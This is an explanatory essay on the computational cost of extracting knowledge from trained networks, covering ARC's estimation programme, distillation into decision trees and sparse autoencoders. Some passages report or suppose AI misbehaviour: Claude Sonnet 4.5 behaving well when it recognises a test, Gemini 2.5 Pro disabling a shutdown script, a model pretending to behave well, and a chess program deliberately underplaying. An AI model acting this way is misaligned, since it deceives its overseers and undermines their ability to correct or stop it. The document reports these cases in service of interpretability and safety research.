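ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic". Roughly, G must derive its estimate from the structure of the network, without assuming that untested inputs resemble tested ones. Suppose a simple analysis of a network predicts an average output of 0, but a hundred test inputs all give 1. Sampling would estimate the average as 1. A mechanistic estimator would return 100/2^n, where n is the number of input bits, because the tests alone don't change its prediction of 0 for the other inputs. It could return 1 only if π explained why those inputs should also give 1.

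ARC argues that such a cautious estimator could keep up with sampling because, if a prediction is wrong by more than chance would allow, something in the structure must be responsible, and π can include it. For example, in the circuit (x₁ and x₂) and (x₂ and x₃), treating the two brackets as independent gives a probability of 1/16 that the output is 1. The correct probability is 1/8, because both brackets use x₂. If π contains this fact, G can correct its estimate without running the circuit.

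Other deviations are due to chance. A circuit with 100 inputs might depend only on the first ten and output 1 on 502 of their 1,024 combinations. The explanation should then be that only ten inputs matter, and G can try every combination to get the exact answer, about 0.49. Sampling would need about 10,000 runs to distinguish this from 0.5. But if G is limited to 512 runs, it will do only slightly better than sampling, which is why the general principle is only that G will match sampling.

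The hardness results of Barceló and colleagues don't rule this out, because the principle concerns approximate averages over typical contexts rather than exact answers in every case. But matching sampling isn't enough to estimate the probability of a catastrophe. For an event with probability 10^(−18), the error bound is useful only when ε is about 10^(−9), and the principle then allows G as much time as 10^18 runs. ARC hopes that an estimator that matches sampling on every network will do much better on trained networks, because they have so much structure. The three-event example shows how this could happen, but the principle doesn't guarantee it.

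### Train and explain

Knowing that an explanation exists doesn't help a developer who can't find it. ARC therefore has a second version of the principle, called "train and explain". Here training is an algorithm T that turns a random seed s into weights θ = T(s). The seed determines the initial weights and the random choice of examples at each step. For every T, there should be an explaining algorithm E that turns the same seed into an explanation π = E(s), with

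Time(E) ≤ O(Time(T)).

G must meet the same time and accuracy requirements as before, but its error is now averaged over seeds as well as contexts. E runs alongside training and adds to π as gradient descent builds structure into the weights.

ARC describes this as an overhead of 100 per cent, since finding π would take as much computation as finding θ. For the model with 10 billion weights described earlier, that would be another 6 × 10^22 operations. The formula allows any constant factor, however, so an overhead of 1,000 per cent would also satisfy it. To answer each question at ε = 0.01, G may then use as much computation as 10,000 runs of the model, or about 2 × 10^14 operations if each run processes one token. Answering about 300 million such questions would take as much computation as finding π.

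This amount of computation doesn't include checking that the explanation is correct. Suppose T tried many sets of weights and kept one whose average output was, by chance, unusually high. E could record this because it had access to the search, but G would have no short way to confirm it. According to ARC, verifying the advice would make G take up to |θ| times as long, which is ten billion times for this model. ARC doesn't think that would be feasible.

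David Matolcsi, who worked at ARC from October 2023 to January 2025, raised a practical problem. Companies often continue training a base model they made earlier, and ARC's explainer would have missed the start of that model's training. ARC might then have to ask the company to train a new model from scratch.

### Networks with random weights

ARC's strongest results are for networks that haven't been trained. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) studies multilayer perceptrons with n neurons in each layer and random Gaussian weights. Its algorithm estimates one such network's average output over random Gaussian inputs from the network's weights. Sampling takes about n²/ε² operations to reach an error of about ε, because each of the 1/ε² runs requires about n² operations per layer.

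Wu and colleagues start with the distribution of the inputs and calculate how each layer changes it, without running the network on any inputs. For example, suppose the value reaching a neuron follows a standard Gaussian distribution, and the neuron replaces negative values with zero. Its average output is then exactly 1/√(2π), or about 0.399. An average of 10,000 random samples would typically be off by about 0.006.

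In later layers the values are no longer exactly Gaussian, and different neurons are correlated. The algorithm describes the distribution of these values with numbers called cumulants. The first-order cumulants are the averages, and the second-order ones are the variances and covariances. Higher orders measure how far the distribution departs from a Gaussian. At each layer the algorithm uses the weights to update the cumulants, then approximates the neurons' nonlinear function with a polynomial to calculate the next set. If it tracks cumulants up to order K, its squared error shrinks in proportion to 1/n^K as the network's width n grows.

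Wu and colleagues prove that, for a fixed number of layers, their best algorithm needs about n/ε² operations, a factor of n fewer than sampling. The theorem covers polynomial activation functions and requires ε² to be at most of order 1/n². The advantage therefore applies only to estimates so precise that sampling would need on the order of n² runs or more. At width 256, n² is about 65,000. For less precise estimates, they prove only that a simpler version matches sampling.

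They also tested networks of width 256 that replace negative values with zero. With four hidden layers, their best algorithms beat sampling across seven orders of magnitude of computation, sometimes reaching the same error with less than a hundredth of the computation. With two hidden layers, the advantage was about a factor of 1,000. With eight, the algorithms did worse than sampling when they tracked cumulants up to order four.

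Their results for rare events are closer to what ARC ultimately needs. In this test, each neuron in the last layer output 1 if its input was above 3 and 0 otherwise. Drawing about 5,700 samples is nearly useless for estimating probabilities well below 1 in 5,700. With the same computation, the algorithm's typical error was under 30 per cent even for probabilities of around 1 in 570,000.

These comparisons count arithmetic operations. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* acknowledges that the algorithms often take longer to run than sampling, because ARC made no serious attempt to optimise them for the hardware.

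### From random networks to trained ones

ARC compares its plan to a proof by induction. Every network starts with random weights, so these results are part of the base case. The inductive step would be a method for updating the explanation after each step of gradient descent.

Trained networks are much harder to handle. In a wide random network, the algorithm can ignore high-order cumulants because they have little effect on the result. Training can make particular ones important, and there are too many to track them all. A layer of 256 neurons has about 175 million combinations of four different neurons. ARC suspects that the estimator could use the explanation to choose which cumulants to track. Another idea is to find a structured distribution from which the trained weights look like a random draw, so that methods for random networks would work again.

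Neither idea has yet produced a general method. By late 2025, ARC had made progress on networks with one very wide hidden layer in which gradient descent trains only the final set of weights. It had worked out what information the explanation should contain and believed it could collect that information during training. If the hidden layer was vastly larger than the input, the estimator could use the information by brute force, but ARC was still looking for an efficient method for other cases. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, from June 2026, says that the group doesn't fully understand a single non-trivial problem of identifying and using structure, and that continued failure on simple examples would be "a huge red flag".

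The methods don't yet fully handle even the base case, because they break down as random networks get deeper. ARC's *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* invited outsiders to improve the methods in a contest run with the company AIcrowd. The warm-up round used networks 256 neurons wide with eight layers. AIcrowd's *Phase 1 of the White-Box Estimation Challenge is LIVE* (2026) increased the depth to 32 layers. AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* (2026) changed the networks to 1,024 neurons wide and 16 layers deep, with entries due by 17 October. The contest's AIcrowd page describes trained networks as the ultimate goal and "remarkably hard".

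*Returning to ARC* (Christiano, August 2026) confirmed that ARC couldn't yet explain even the simplest trained networks. Christiano said that explaining the AlgZoo models, a collection of tiny networks trained on algorithmic tasks, would be a huge milestone. One of these models has only 432 weights and finds the second-largest of ten numbers.

### Christiano's odds

Christiano divides ARC's plan into two bets. The first is that every computational phenomenon has a good explanation, which he considers very likely. The second is that explaining a phenomenon isn't much harder than finding it, and he gives this less than an even chance. The compute needed for extraction depends on the second bet.

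His evidence comes from the history of mathematics. Mathematicians have found thousands of surprising patterns by hand and have reliably explained them the same way. Gradient descent now finds much more complicated patterns, so perhaps it could find their explanations too. This is some reason for optimism, but people may be most likely to notice patterns they can understand. The record is also weak evidence that explaining a pattern takes about as much work as finding it, since a pattern that someone noticed in an afternoon may have taken decades to explain.

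Matolcsi has suggested the Hadamard conjecture as a possible counterexample to ARC's principle. The conjecture is that for every multiple of four, there is a square grid with that many rows, filled with 1s and −1s, in which any two rows agree in exactly half their places. Mathematicians overwhelmingly expect this to be true, but he and his colleagues at ARC couldn't find a simple argument for it. The principle implies that either the conjecture is false or it has a simple explanation they missed.

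One commenter told Christiano that his plan sounded like a bet on P = NP. He replied that the plan might well fail, but that it had little to do with whether P = NP. An explainer that follows training only has to keep up with the particular search that produced the network, not solve arbitrary circuits.

Christiano gives ARC about a 10 per cent chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers' work obsolete. Those goals include finding explanations automatically and efficiently, applying the methods to models trained on real-world data, and answering questions that can't be answered by sampling. He says ARC is prepared to drop any method that scales worse than training. If the plan is going to fail, he thinks there is a significant chance ARC will know within 6 to 12 months.

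Even a successful explanation might still not let a person read what the model knows. Christiano expects an explanation of a chess program to predict how often the program wins from a given position, using less computation than playing the games. If the program deliberately played badly in some positions, the explanation would predict a lower chance of winning there, but it wouldn't show that the bad play was deliberate.

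### Facts that have no explanation

Matolcsi doubted that ARC's plan could work when he left the organization, and he put the chance of full success at roughly zero. He published his objections in 2025, and Christiano answered them in 2026 after returning to ARC.

One objection concerns facts that a model simply learns from its data. Given "Barack", a language model will predict "Obama", but nothing inside the model explains why that was the president's name. An explanation of the model has to leave some such facts unexplained. But if it can also leave unexplained why the model behaves well whenever someone asks it to, it will be useless for detecting a model that only pretends to behave well. Matolcsi saw no clear way to decide which facts can be left unexplained.

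Christiano replied that ARC now intends to explain everything that happens in a purely computational setting. In chess, for instance, an explanation should predict how much losing a queen reduces a program's chance of winning, instead of taking the queen's value as given. Only facts about data from an unknown source can go unexplained, and the method should prefer the simplest ones. It is a simple fact about the data that "Obama" follows "Barack", but the fact that a certain model always behaves well is about as complicated as the model itself, so the method should look for simpler facts that imply it. This rule is clearer than ARC's earlier one, but no one has shown that it works on a trained network.

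Matolcsi also worried about how an explainer would divide its computation. A model might have learned that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth without having learned the connection between the two. An explainer that gets credit for deeper explanations could use all its computation rediscovering gravity and never reach the part of the model that matters for safety. Finding explanations that the model hasn't learned could also take far more computation than training it.

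Christiano answers that ARC no longer plans to choose which behaviours to explain. It wants a single explanation, about as large as the model, that grows during training and helps to answer typical questions. The estimator would work out unimportant details when someone asks about them, using an amount of computation that depends on the precision required. Answering a very specific question might require extra advice, roughly as long as the question. He concedes that ARC still has to decide which facts about the outside world to learn. He proposes learning whatever is needed to predict the model's training loss, which should include anything the model could have learned from the data.

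The same approach would apply to models that use outside tools. Matolcsi pointed out that explaining why a model succeeds at a task may require knowing why a Python interpreter works or what is on the internet. Christiano would have the explainer learn facts such as "the calculator gives correct answers" and take them as given when explaining the model. In the earlier discussion, another ARC researcher agreed that any realistic safety application would face the problem of unexplained facts about data.

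Christiano wants to deal with that problem after ARC can explain networks in purely computational settings, where researchers can't excuse a failure by calling something a brute fact. He accepts that this makes the early part of the plan more ambitious. Matolcsi replied that he was no longer close enough to the work to respond in detail. In his original objections, he had written that a method able to explain several networks trained on different algorithmic tasks would surprise him greatly and give him hope for the larger plan.

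## The view that trained networks hold knowledge in an easily read form

Extraction could also take far less computation than training. On this view, training does the difficult search, and the finished network keeps the main steps of its computation in its activations, where a simple program can find them. The computer scientist Enric Boix-Adserà has made the most detailed argument for this view. He started from distillation, which means replacing a trained model with a simpler one that behaves nearly the same.

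### Copying what a model does

Engineers first used distillation to save computation. Cristian Bucilă and colleagues introduced the idea in 2006 as model compression, and Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues gave it its present name in 2015. *Distilling Model Knowledge* (Papamakarios, 2015) describes a general recipe in which a large model (the teacher) and a smaller one (the student) process the same inputs. A formula measures the difference between their outputs, and gradient descent adjusts the student's weights to reduce it. This doesn't require anyone to look inside the teacher. The outputs are often probabilities. If the teacher gives a picture a 90 per cent chance of showing a dog, 9 per cent a wolf and 1 per cent a car, the student gets more information than it would from the label "dog".

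Once a teacher model exists, training a student to copy it can take little computation. In *Distillation Scaling Laws*, Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025) compared this method, distillation, with ordinary training for language models of 143 million to 12.6 billion weights. For the same computation, distillation from an existing teacher gave a better student, up to a limit that grows with the student's size. With enough data and computation, ordinary training does at least as well. Ordinary training is also the better choice if the developer would have to train a teacher for just one student.

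The saving depends on the teacher. *Unpacking the Compute Efficiency of Strong-to-Weak OPD against GRPO* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares reinforcement learning, which rewards a student model for correct answers, with a form of distillation in which the student writes its own answers and a teacher scores every token. When the teacher was a copy of the student already trained by reinforcement learning on mathematics, the student matched it with a fiftieth of the computation that the reinforcement learning had taken. Distillation from outside teachers generally gave lower accuracy than reinforcement learning for the same computation. Merging two specialist models into one student added only 5.2 per cent to the computation spent on training the specialists, and merging four added 8 per cent.

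Small student models can't learn everything a large teacher model can do. In *Scaling properties of same-family on-policy distillation*, Bao, Li and colleagues (2026) distilled mathematical skill between models of 0.5 to 14 billion weights. They found that increasing the teacher's size helped only up to about the student's own size. The smallest student scored 40.8 per cent on the test with a teacher of 3 billion weights, but only 37.7 per cent with one of 14 billion. This is discouraging for anyone hoping to distil a large model into one small enough to read.

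A student is also usually no easier to read than its teacher. In *What Survives Distillation?*, Faumi and Sumanathilaka (2026) compared two known circuits in the 12-layer language model GPT-2 with their counterparts in its six-layer student, DistilGPT-2. The first circuit completes sentences such as "Anna and Tom went to the park. Tom gave a ball to" with the name that appears only once. GPT-2 ranked the right name higher 94.8 per cent of the time and the student 35.2 per cent, which is worse than guessing, and they found no trace of the circuit's final stage in the student. The second circuit, which makes sure that an event ends in a later year than it began, survived, but its main component moved from layer 9 to layer 4. Anyone who had understood GPT-2 would still have had to analyse the student afresh. This is a single pair of small models, but *Distilled Circuits* (2025) also notes that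 students often develop their own ways of approximating a teacher. *Circuit Distillation* (2025) transfers a chosen mechanism to the student, which is possible only if researchers have already found it in the teacher.

The student can be a decision tree instead of a neural network. A decision tree is a flowchart that tests one input at a time and branches on the result until it reaches a leaf, which gives the output. People can read a small decision tree directly. Researchers have distilled networks into trees since the 1990s, mostly using methods with no guaranteed running time.

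### Distillation as a mathematical problem

Boix-Adserà (2024), in *Towards a theory of model distillation*, starts from a standard definition of learning, called probably approximately correct (PAC) learning. A learner receives n random inputs from an unknown distribution D, together with the labels that an unknown function f gives them. It must return a function g from some chosen class, such as small decision trees. The error of g is

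Pr_{x∼D}[g(x) ≠ f(x)],

and the learner succeeds if this is at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ.

PAC-distillation keeps the same goal but gives the algorithm the model f itself, for example as a list of weights. A source class F of models is (ε, δ)-distillable into a target class G, with n samples and in time t, if one algorithm works within those limits for every f in F and every distribution D. Distillation can't be harder than learning, because an algorithm that has f can compute the labels and then run any learning method. Boix-Adserà asks how much easier distillation can be.

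Sometimes running the network is enough to find out what it knows. Suppose a network has 100 yes-or-no inputs but its output depends on only six of them. Theorists conjecture that finding those six from noisy examples takes about 100^6, or 10^12, operations. With the network, one can take two inputs that give different outputs and change one to match the other in half of the positions where they differ. The new input's output must differ from that of one of the two originals, which halves the number of positions to search. About seven halvings isolate one of the six positions. A few hundred runs are enough to find all six and work out how the output depends on them. However, a decision tree with 64 leaves may test 63 different inputs, and a table of all their combinations would have 2^63 rows. For trees, Boix-Adserà also uses the network's activations.

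### From a network to a tree

His extra assumption is the linear representation property. Let φ(x) be the list of activations of all m neurons when the network processes x, and let 𝒢 be a set of functions of the input. The network has the property with bound τ if, for every g in 𝒢, there is a list of weights w such that

w · φ(x) = g(x) for all x, and ‖w‖ ≤ τ.

A weighted sum of the activations gives the value of g exactly. The length of the weight vector, ‖w‖ (the square root of the sum of the squared weights), must not exceed τ. Without this limit, a readout could use very large weights to magnify faint traces of quantities that play no real part in the computation.

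For a decision tree, 𝒢 contains one function for each path that starts at the root. The function equals 1 when the input follows that path and 0 otherwise. Suppose the tree tests x₅ first, then x₉ if x₅ is 1 and x₂ if x₅ is 0. The functions then include "x₅", "x₅ and x₉" and "(not x₅) and x₂". The assumption is that all of these values are available in the network's activations, even though nobody programmed it to compute a tree.

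The algorithm first searches for the paths and then joins them together:

1. List every single input and its negation. With 100 inputs, that makes 200 candidates.
2. For each candidate, fit a linear probe, a weighted sum of activations that tries to reproduce the candidate's value on random inputs. Keep the candidates for which a probe with small enough weights succeeds.
3. Extend each survivor by one more input or negation, and test the longer candidates in the same way. Repeat this down to the depth of the tree.
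4. For each candidate path, estimate from samples how much more often the network outputs 1 than 0 on inputs that follow it.
5. Working up from the longest paths, find the best subtree of each size below each candidate, until the best complete tree emerges.

In the example, if only "x₅" and "not x₅" survive the first round, the second round has 396 candidates instead of all 19,800 pairs. A few wrong candidates only add work, because the last step picks the tree that agrees best with the network. That step measures agreement by adding the estimates for leaves that output 1 and subtracting the estimates for leaves that output 0. A total of 1 means complete agreement, and 0.98 means that the tree and the network agree on 99 per cent of inputs.

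The bound on the weights keeps the search manageable. Boix-Adserà proves that if no list of activations is longer than B, at most 2^(3k+4)τ²B² different paths of length k can pass the test. This limit doesn't depend on the number of inputs, whereas the number of possible paths grows roughly as d^k.

### Compared with other ways of finding the tree

Let d be the number of inputs, s the number of leaves and r the depth. If all inputs are equally likely, the algorithm's running time is polynomial in d, s, m, 1/ε, τ and B. It can ignore very deep branches because a random input rarely reaches them. With 64 leaves and ε = 0.01, it needs to search only about 13 levels. Under other distributions, most inputs might follow the deepest branch, so the algorithm can't ignore it, and the running time also includes a power of 2^r. In a balanced tree with 64 leaves, 2^r is only 64, but a lopsided tree with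 64 leaves can be 63 levels deep, which makes 2^r equal to 2^63.

The best general method for learning decision trees from examples, which Ehrenfeucht and Haussler published in 1989, takes time d^O(log s). With d = 100 and s = 64 leaves, log s is 6 and d^(log s) is 10^12, while a polynomial such as d²s² is about 4 × 10^7. At a billion operations a second, the first takes about 17 minutes and the second about 0.04 seconds. With 4,096 leaves, the times are about 30 million years and less than three minutes. The 1989 method may also return a tree far larger than the target tree.

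These figures show how the two kinds of formula grow, but d²s² is not the actual amount of computation Boix-Adserà's algorithm needs. For paths of length 6, his proof allows up to about 10^8 × τ²B² candidates, which would be 10^12 if τB were 100. The theorem therefore doesn't guarantee less computation at this size. However, when d doubles, the number of candidates only doubles, while d^6 grows 64-fold.

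Query learning lies between the two, because the learner can run the network on any input but doesn't see the activations. For uniformly distributed inputs, the fastest known method that returns a tree takes about d² × s^O(log log s) time, or roughly 5 × 10^8 in the example if the hidden constants are 1. If the answer needn't be a tree, polynomial time is enough. *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory* (2025) recounts how Kushilevitz and Mansour proved this. Their method returns a polynomial that predicts the tree's output well, but a person can't follow it as they would a flowchart, so here too copying the behaviour is easier than putting it in a readable form.

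Koch, Strassle and Tan (2023), in *Properly learning decision trees with queries is NP-hard*, prove that finding a decision tree of the right size is NP-hard for arbitrary distributions. The problem stays hard even if the algorithm receives a complete description of the function, and even if that description is itself a decision tree. Access to the weights is therefore not enough without further structure. Boix-Adserà avoids this hardness result by assuming the linear representation property and accepting the factor of 2^r.

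Koch, Strassle and Tan argued in *Superpolynomial lower bounds for decision tree learning and testing* (2022) that turning an explicitly given function into a decision tree takes more than polynomial time, even if the tree may be larger than necessary. They assumed a randomised form of the exponential time hypothesis. OpenAI's 3-SAT algorithm of October 2026 also refutes that form, so their theorem no longer supports the conclusion.

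### Three hundred samples

Boix-Adserà also asks how much data distillation needs if computation is unlimited. If perfect distillation is possible, meaning some method can reach any desired accuracy without enlarging the target class, then log(1/δ)/ε samples are enough, up to a constant factor, however complicated the two classes are. For ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, this is ln(20)/0.01, or about 300.

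The distiller already has f, so it needs samples only to identify which inputs matter. It picks a function from the target class that agrees with f on a finite set of inputs large enough to contain all the samples. This fails only if more than 1 per cent of the distribution lies outside that set and every sample missed that region. The chance that 300 samples all miss a region with 1 per cent of the probability is 0.99^300, or about 4.9 per cent.

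The bound limits only the number of samples, not the amount of computation. If a network with 100 yes-or-no inputs computes some small tree, then under the same theory, distillation needs no samples, because a distiller with unlimited time could compare the network with every small tree on all 2^100 inputs. The bound also does not apply when nothing in the target class matches the network exactly and the aim is to find the best approximation. Boix-Adserà constructs a case in which getting within 1 percentage point of the best possible error takes at least a quarter as many samples as there are inputs. Distilling a language model into anything much simpler would presumably require this kind of approximation.

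### Experiments with random trees

To test whether trained networks have the property, Boix-Adserà generated five random trees of each depth from 2 to 5, all with 100 inputs. He trained a five-layer network on examples from each tree, using a million for the deepest trees and 100,000 for the others. He then ran the algorithm, modified to keep a set number of candidates in each round, those whose probes had the lowest error, instead of applying a fixed threshold.

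| Depth | Candidates kept per round | Average number of probes | Share of all possible probes | Accuracy of the five extracted trees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 2,141 | 10.7% | 100% for all |
| 3 | 50 | 18,341 | 1.4% | 100% for all |
| 4 | 200 | 93,519 | 0.15% | 100% for all |
| 5 | 10 | 7,930 | 0.0003% | 69% to 81% |
| 5 | 1,000 | 539,362 | 0.02% | 100% for four, 97% for one |

The networks had evidently stored the trees' intermediate steps in a form that linear probes could read. But the number of probes rose about sixfold from depth 4 to depth 5, and solving half a million small fitting problems may take at least as much computation as training one five-layer network. The experiment supports the assumption better than it supports the claim that extraction takes less computation than training. The networks had also learned only random trees.

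### Straight and curved features

There is good general reason to expect linear representations, because each layer of a network starts by taking weighted sums of the previous layer's activations. A fact that a weighted sum can pick out is therefore easy for the next layer to use. Researchers have found many such facts in language models. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) lists many examples, including grammatical gender, the sentiment of film reviews, the latitude and longitude of places, and the relation between a country and its capital.

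Whether a probe succeeds can depend on which categories the researcher chooses. Lee and colleagues describe a model trained on moves from the board game Othello. The state of the board was easy to read from the model with linear probes, but only when the probes distinguished the current player's pieces from the opponent's. Their accuracy was then 99 per cent, compared with 62 to 75 per cent when they distinguished black pieces from white.

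Other features are not linear. In GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, the days of the week lie on a circle, as do the months. In several models, the numbers used in addition lie on a spiral. For the relation between a company and its chief executive, researchers found no linear representation, although the models had learned the facts. A relation tends to be represented linearly when the two names it connects often occur together in the training data. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) concludes that the claim that all features are linear directions is "almost certainly false" for language models, but that many features are close enough to linear for the approximation to be useful.

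A curved feature can take little computation to read. Suppose seven days lie at equal distances around a circle. The weighted sum that comes closest to being 1 on Monday and 0 on every other day gives 0.43 on Monday and 0.32 on Sunday and Tuesday, so the property fails badly. But a reader who knows about the circle can take two weighted sums, compute the angle and name the day in a handful of operations. Discovering that there is a circle takes more computation, and the theorem gives no method for doing it.

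A model may not use a feature even when a linear probe can read it. Lee and colleagues therefore distinguish the claim that a feature is readable from the claim that it affects the output. Testing the second claim requires changing the activations and observing the effect. They also argue that a claim of linearity has meaning only for a particular model, layer, feature and set of inputs, and that theorems that assume linearity, including Boix-Adserà's, do not apply where it fails. His version of the assumption is especially demanding because it must hold for every input. His algorithm also fits its probes on uniformly random inputs, even if the network will only receive a narrow range of natural ones.

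### Beyond small trees

Boix-Adserà thinks decision trees and very small circuits are almost certainly too limited for a large language model, partly because such a model memorises so much. He suggests other targets, such as a large memory joined to a short program, or a large circuit with many nodes that stand for concepts people understand. He offers no algorithm for any of these.

Extending the theorem would require the network to represent nearly every intermediate step of the new description linearly, or in some other form the algorithm can recognise. Having only some linear features isn't enough, because if the tree algorithm's probe for one step fails, the search never reaches anything below that step.

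The algorithm would also need a way to propose candidates. For a tree, it can build every candidate from the inputs and compute its correct value, such as whether x₅ and x₉ are both 1. Nobody has a similar method for listing the concepts in a language model, and fitting a probe for "the speaker is bluffing" requires examples where someone already knows the answer.

Finally, the number of candidates that pass would have to stay manageable. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store Under the Linear Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) proves that a layer can hold exponentially more features than it has neurons, even if each feature must be readable by a weighted sum. Linear features could therefore more plausibly account for complex behaviour, but a complete list might be far too long to extract. Answering a question about one known feature would still take only a single probe.

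## The view that only a partial account is affordable

Some researchers accept that a full account of a large model may exist but think that finding it would take more time and computation than it is worth. They prefer to study chosen questions, such as whether a model can tell when someone is testing it. The best-known example is Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team, which studies the internal workings of networks. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), the team explained why it had given up trying to reverse-engineer networks completely. Its leader, Neel Nanda, helped found the field. The podcast host Robert Wiblin, introducing an interview with Nanda that year, reported that Nanda now considers the field's most ambitious vision "probably dead".

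### One question about one model

The team's main example comes from Anthropic. Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic ran its usual tests for misaligned behaviour and measured a rate of 0 per cent. But the model had become much better at recognising tests and behaved well when it noticed one, so the result was less reassuring than it looked. Anthropic's researchers found a direction in the model's activations that corresponded to this awareness and subtracted it while the model ran. The rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8 per cent.

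The direction that worked best came from a single pair of contrasting prompts. Computing the difference between two activations takes two runs of the model, which is almost no computation compared with training, though the researchers also had to test the result. They didn't need to know much else about Sonnet. The direction may also have contained something related to misbehaviour, in which case subtracting it could have caused the bad behaviour. The DeepMind team doubts that this happened but considers it important to check.

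Sometimes the team doesn't need activations. In one experiment, Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished a set of mathematics problems. The team read the model's written reasoning and found that conflicting instructions had confused it. When the prompt made clear that shutdown took priority over the problems, the model always complied. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) argues for choosing research by its results on tasks like these, as long as the tasks are connected to a real safety goal.

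This preference partly reflects the team's view that networks have some clear structure, which accounts for the main features of their behaviour, and a long tail of messy rules of thumb that also improve performance. Interpretability research has made progress on the clear structure and very little on the rest. If this view is right, each further part of a full account will tend to take more work and explain less.

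### Sparse autoencoders

The team had spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, which at the time looked like a possible route to a full account. A sparse autoencoder rewrites each activation as a combination of a few items, called features, from a very long list. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) gives the usual definition. For an activation x, the autoencoder computes

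f(x) = σ(W_enc x + b_enc) and x̂ = W_dec f(x) + b_dec.

The first step, the encoder, produces one number for each feature. The function σ typically replaces negative numbers with zero. The second step, the decoder, adds up the features' directions in those proportions to get x̂, an approximation of x. Gradient descent adjusts the weights W and b to make

‖x − x̂‖² + λ(|f₁(x)| + |f₂(x)| + …)

as small as possible on average over a large amount of text. The first part measures the error of the approximation. The second discourages the autoencoder from using many features at once, and λ sets the balance between the two.

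Suppose an activation is the pair (3, 4), and the list contains the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The autoencoder could reproduce the activation exactly with 3 of the first direction and 4 of the second, for a penalty of 7λ, or with 5 of the third alone, for a penalty of 5λ. Training favours the single feature because its penalty is lower. Researchers hope that such features correspond to ideas people recognise, although nobody specifies those ideas in advance. A person or another model then has to read passages in which a feature is active and work out what it stands for.

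### How the error falls

Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, measured what a longer list achieves. They worked at OpenAI and trained autoencoders on one layer of GPT-4. Instead of using a penalty, they kept only the k largest entries of f(x) and set the others to zero. With m features, the error followed the formula

L(m, k) = A(k) m^(−α(k)) + B(k),

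where L is the squared error divided by the error from always guessing the average activation. For k = 50, their coefficients give about 1.68 m^(−0.18) + 0.19. A million features then leave an error of about 0.33, and 16 million leave 0.27. However long the list, the formula never goes below 0.19.

Even the reducible part of the error takes a lot of computation to remove. Halving it takes about 46 times as many features. The number of training tokens grows roughly as m^0.65, where m is the number of features, and the encoder's computation per token grows in proportion to m, so halving the reducible error takes about 550 times as much computation. Gao and colleagues also found that larger language models need more features to reach the same error.

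Their largest autoencoder had 16 million features and trained on 40 billion tokens. When they replaced GPT-4's activations at that layer with the autoencoder's approximations, the model predicted text only as well as one trained with about 10 per cent of GPT-4's computation. The autoencoder evidently missed parts of the activations that contribute a good deal to GPT-4's predictions.

In 2024, Anthropic also reported extracting millions of features from the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet. It warned that these were a small part of what the model had learned, and that finding all the features with the same method would take far more computation than training the model. One of its autoencoders had 34 million features, of which only 12 million were ever active. Gao and colleagues largely solved the problem of inactive features, which made up only 7 per cent of their largest autoencoder. *Efficient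 Dictionary Learning with Switch Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) divided the autoencoder into smaller ones. In experiments on GPT-2, this often reached the same error with about a tenth of the computation, which is a large saving but much smaller than a factor of 550.

### The largest released sets

Google DeepMind has published the largest collections of sparse autoencoders. *Gemma Scope* (2024) covers every layer of two small language models, Gemma 2 2B and 9B, and a few layers of a larger one. It contains more than 400 autoencoders and 30 million features, many of which probably overlap. According to Google DeepMind (2024), producing it took about 15 per cent as much computation as training the 9B model. A broad but incomplete set of features can thus be produced with much less computation than training requires.

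The second collection covers the Gemma 3 models, which have up to 27 billion weights. To make it, Google DeepMind (2025) stored about 110 petabytes of data, roughly five times as much as for the first collection, and trained more than a trillion weights. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) also includes networks whose features can span several layers. The computation for these networks grows with the square of the number of layers if they are trained with a straightforward method. McDougall and colleagues found a way to make it grow roughly in proportion to the number of layers, but still trained the versions that span every layer only for the two smallest models.

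Part of the activations still remains unexplained. The DeepMind team notes that larger autoencoders capture concepts that smaller ones leave in the error, so the error can't be mere noise. In *The Geometric Wall*, Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2026) looked for another cause. They analysed 844 autoencoders from the first Gemma Scope, covering all 68 layers of the two smaller models, and measured the shape that the activations form at each layer.

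A few features can describe only a flat region, but the activations tend to lie on a curved surface. The autoencoder's task is a little like covering a dome with flat tiles. Smaller tiles fit better, but the number needed rises steeply with the number of dimensions. On a ten-dimensional surface, halving the tiles' width takes about a thousand times as many. In the 9B model, a measure of curvature accounted for 93 per cent of the variation between layers in how quickly error fell as the list of features grew.

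Curvature and dimension tend to rise together in real models, so Zaher and colleagues also trained autoencoders on 150 artificial surfaces where they could vary each separately. The number of dimensions mostly determined how fast the error fell, and curvature was the best predictor of how much remained at the largest size. Flat surfaces left almost no error. A much longer list might still remove the error in real models, since Zaher and colleagues could study only the sizes DeepMind had released. Some of those autoencoders had also trained for longer than others.

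A large error would matter less if the features were good enough for practical work, but the DeepMind team found mixed results. It had expected classifiers built on sparse features to work better on unfamiliar data than ordinary classifiers, and mostly they did not. In the Sonnet case, too, autoencoder features did no better than the direction from two prompts. Autoencoders were more useful when researchers didn't know what to look for. They revealed, for example, that models represent whether they can recall facts about a person or thing. The team therefore still uses them for discovery, but has made research on improving them a lower priority.

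### What rare knowledge costs

A full account has to include knowledge that a model hardly ever uses. If a concept comes up once in every billion tokens, and an autoencoder needs a thousand examples to learn a feature for it, then training requires activations from about 10^12 tokens. The autoencoders in the first Gemma Scope were trained on 4 to 16 billion tokens each, which would include the concept about 4 to 16 times. The 40 billion tokens that Gao and colleagues used would include it about 40 times. They also count a feature as dead if it hasn't been active in 10 million tokens, so even a perfect feature for this concept would be counted as dead about 99 per cent of the time.

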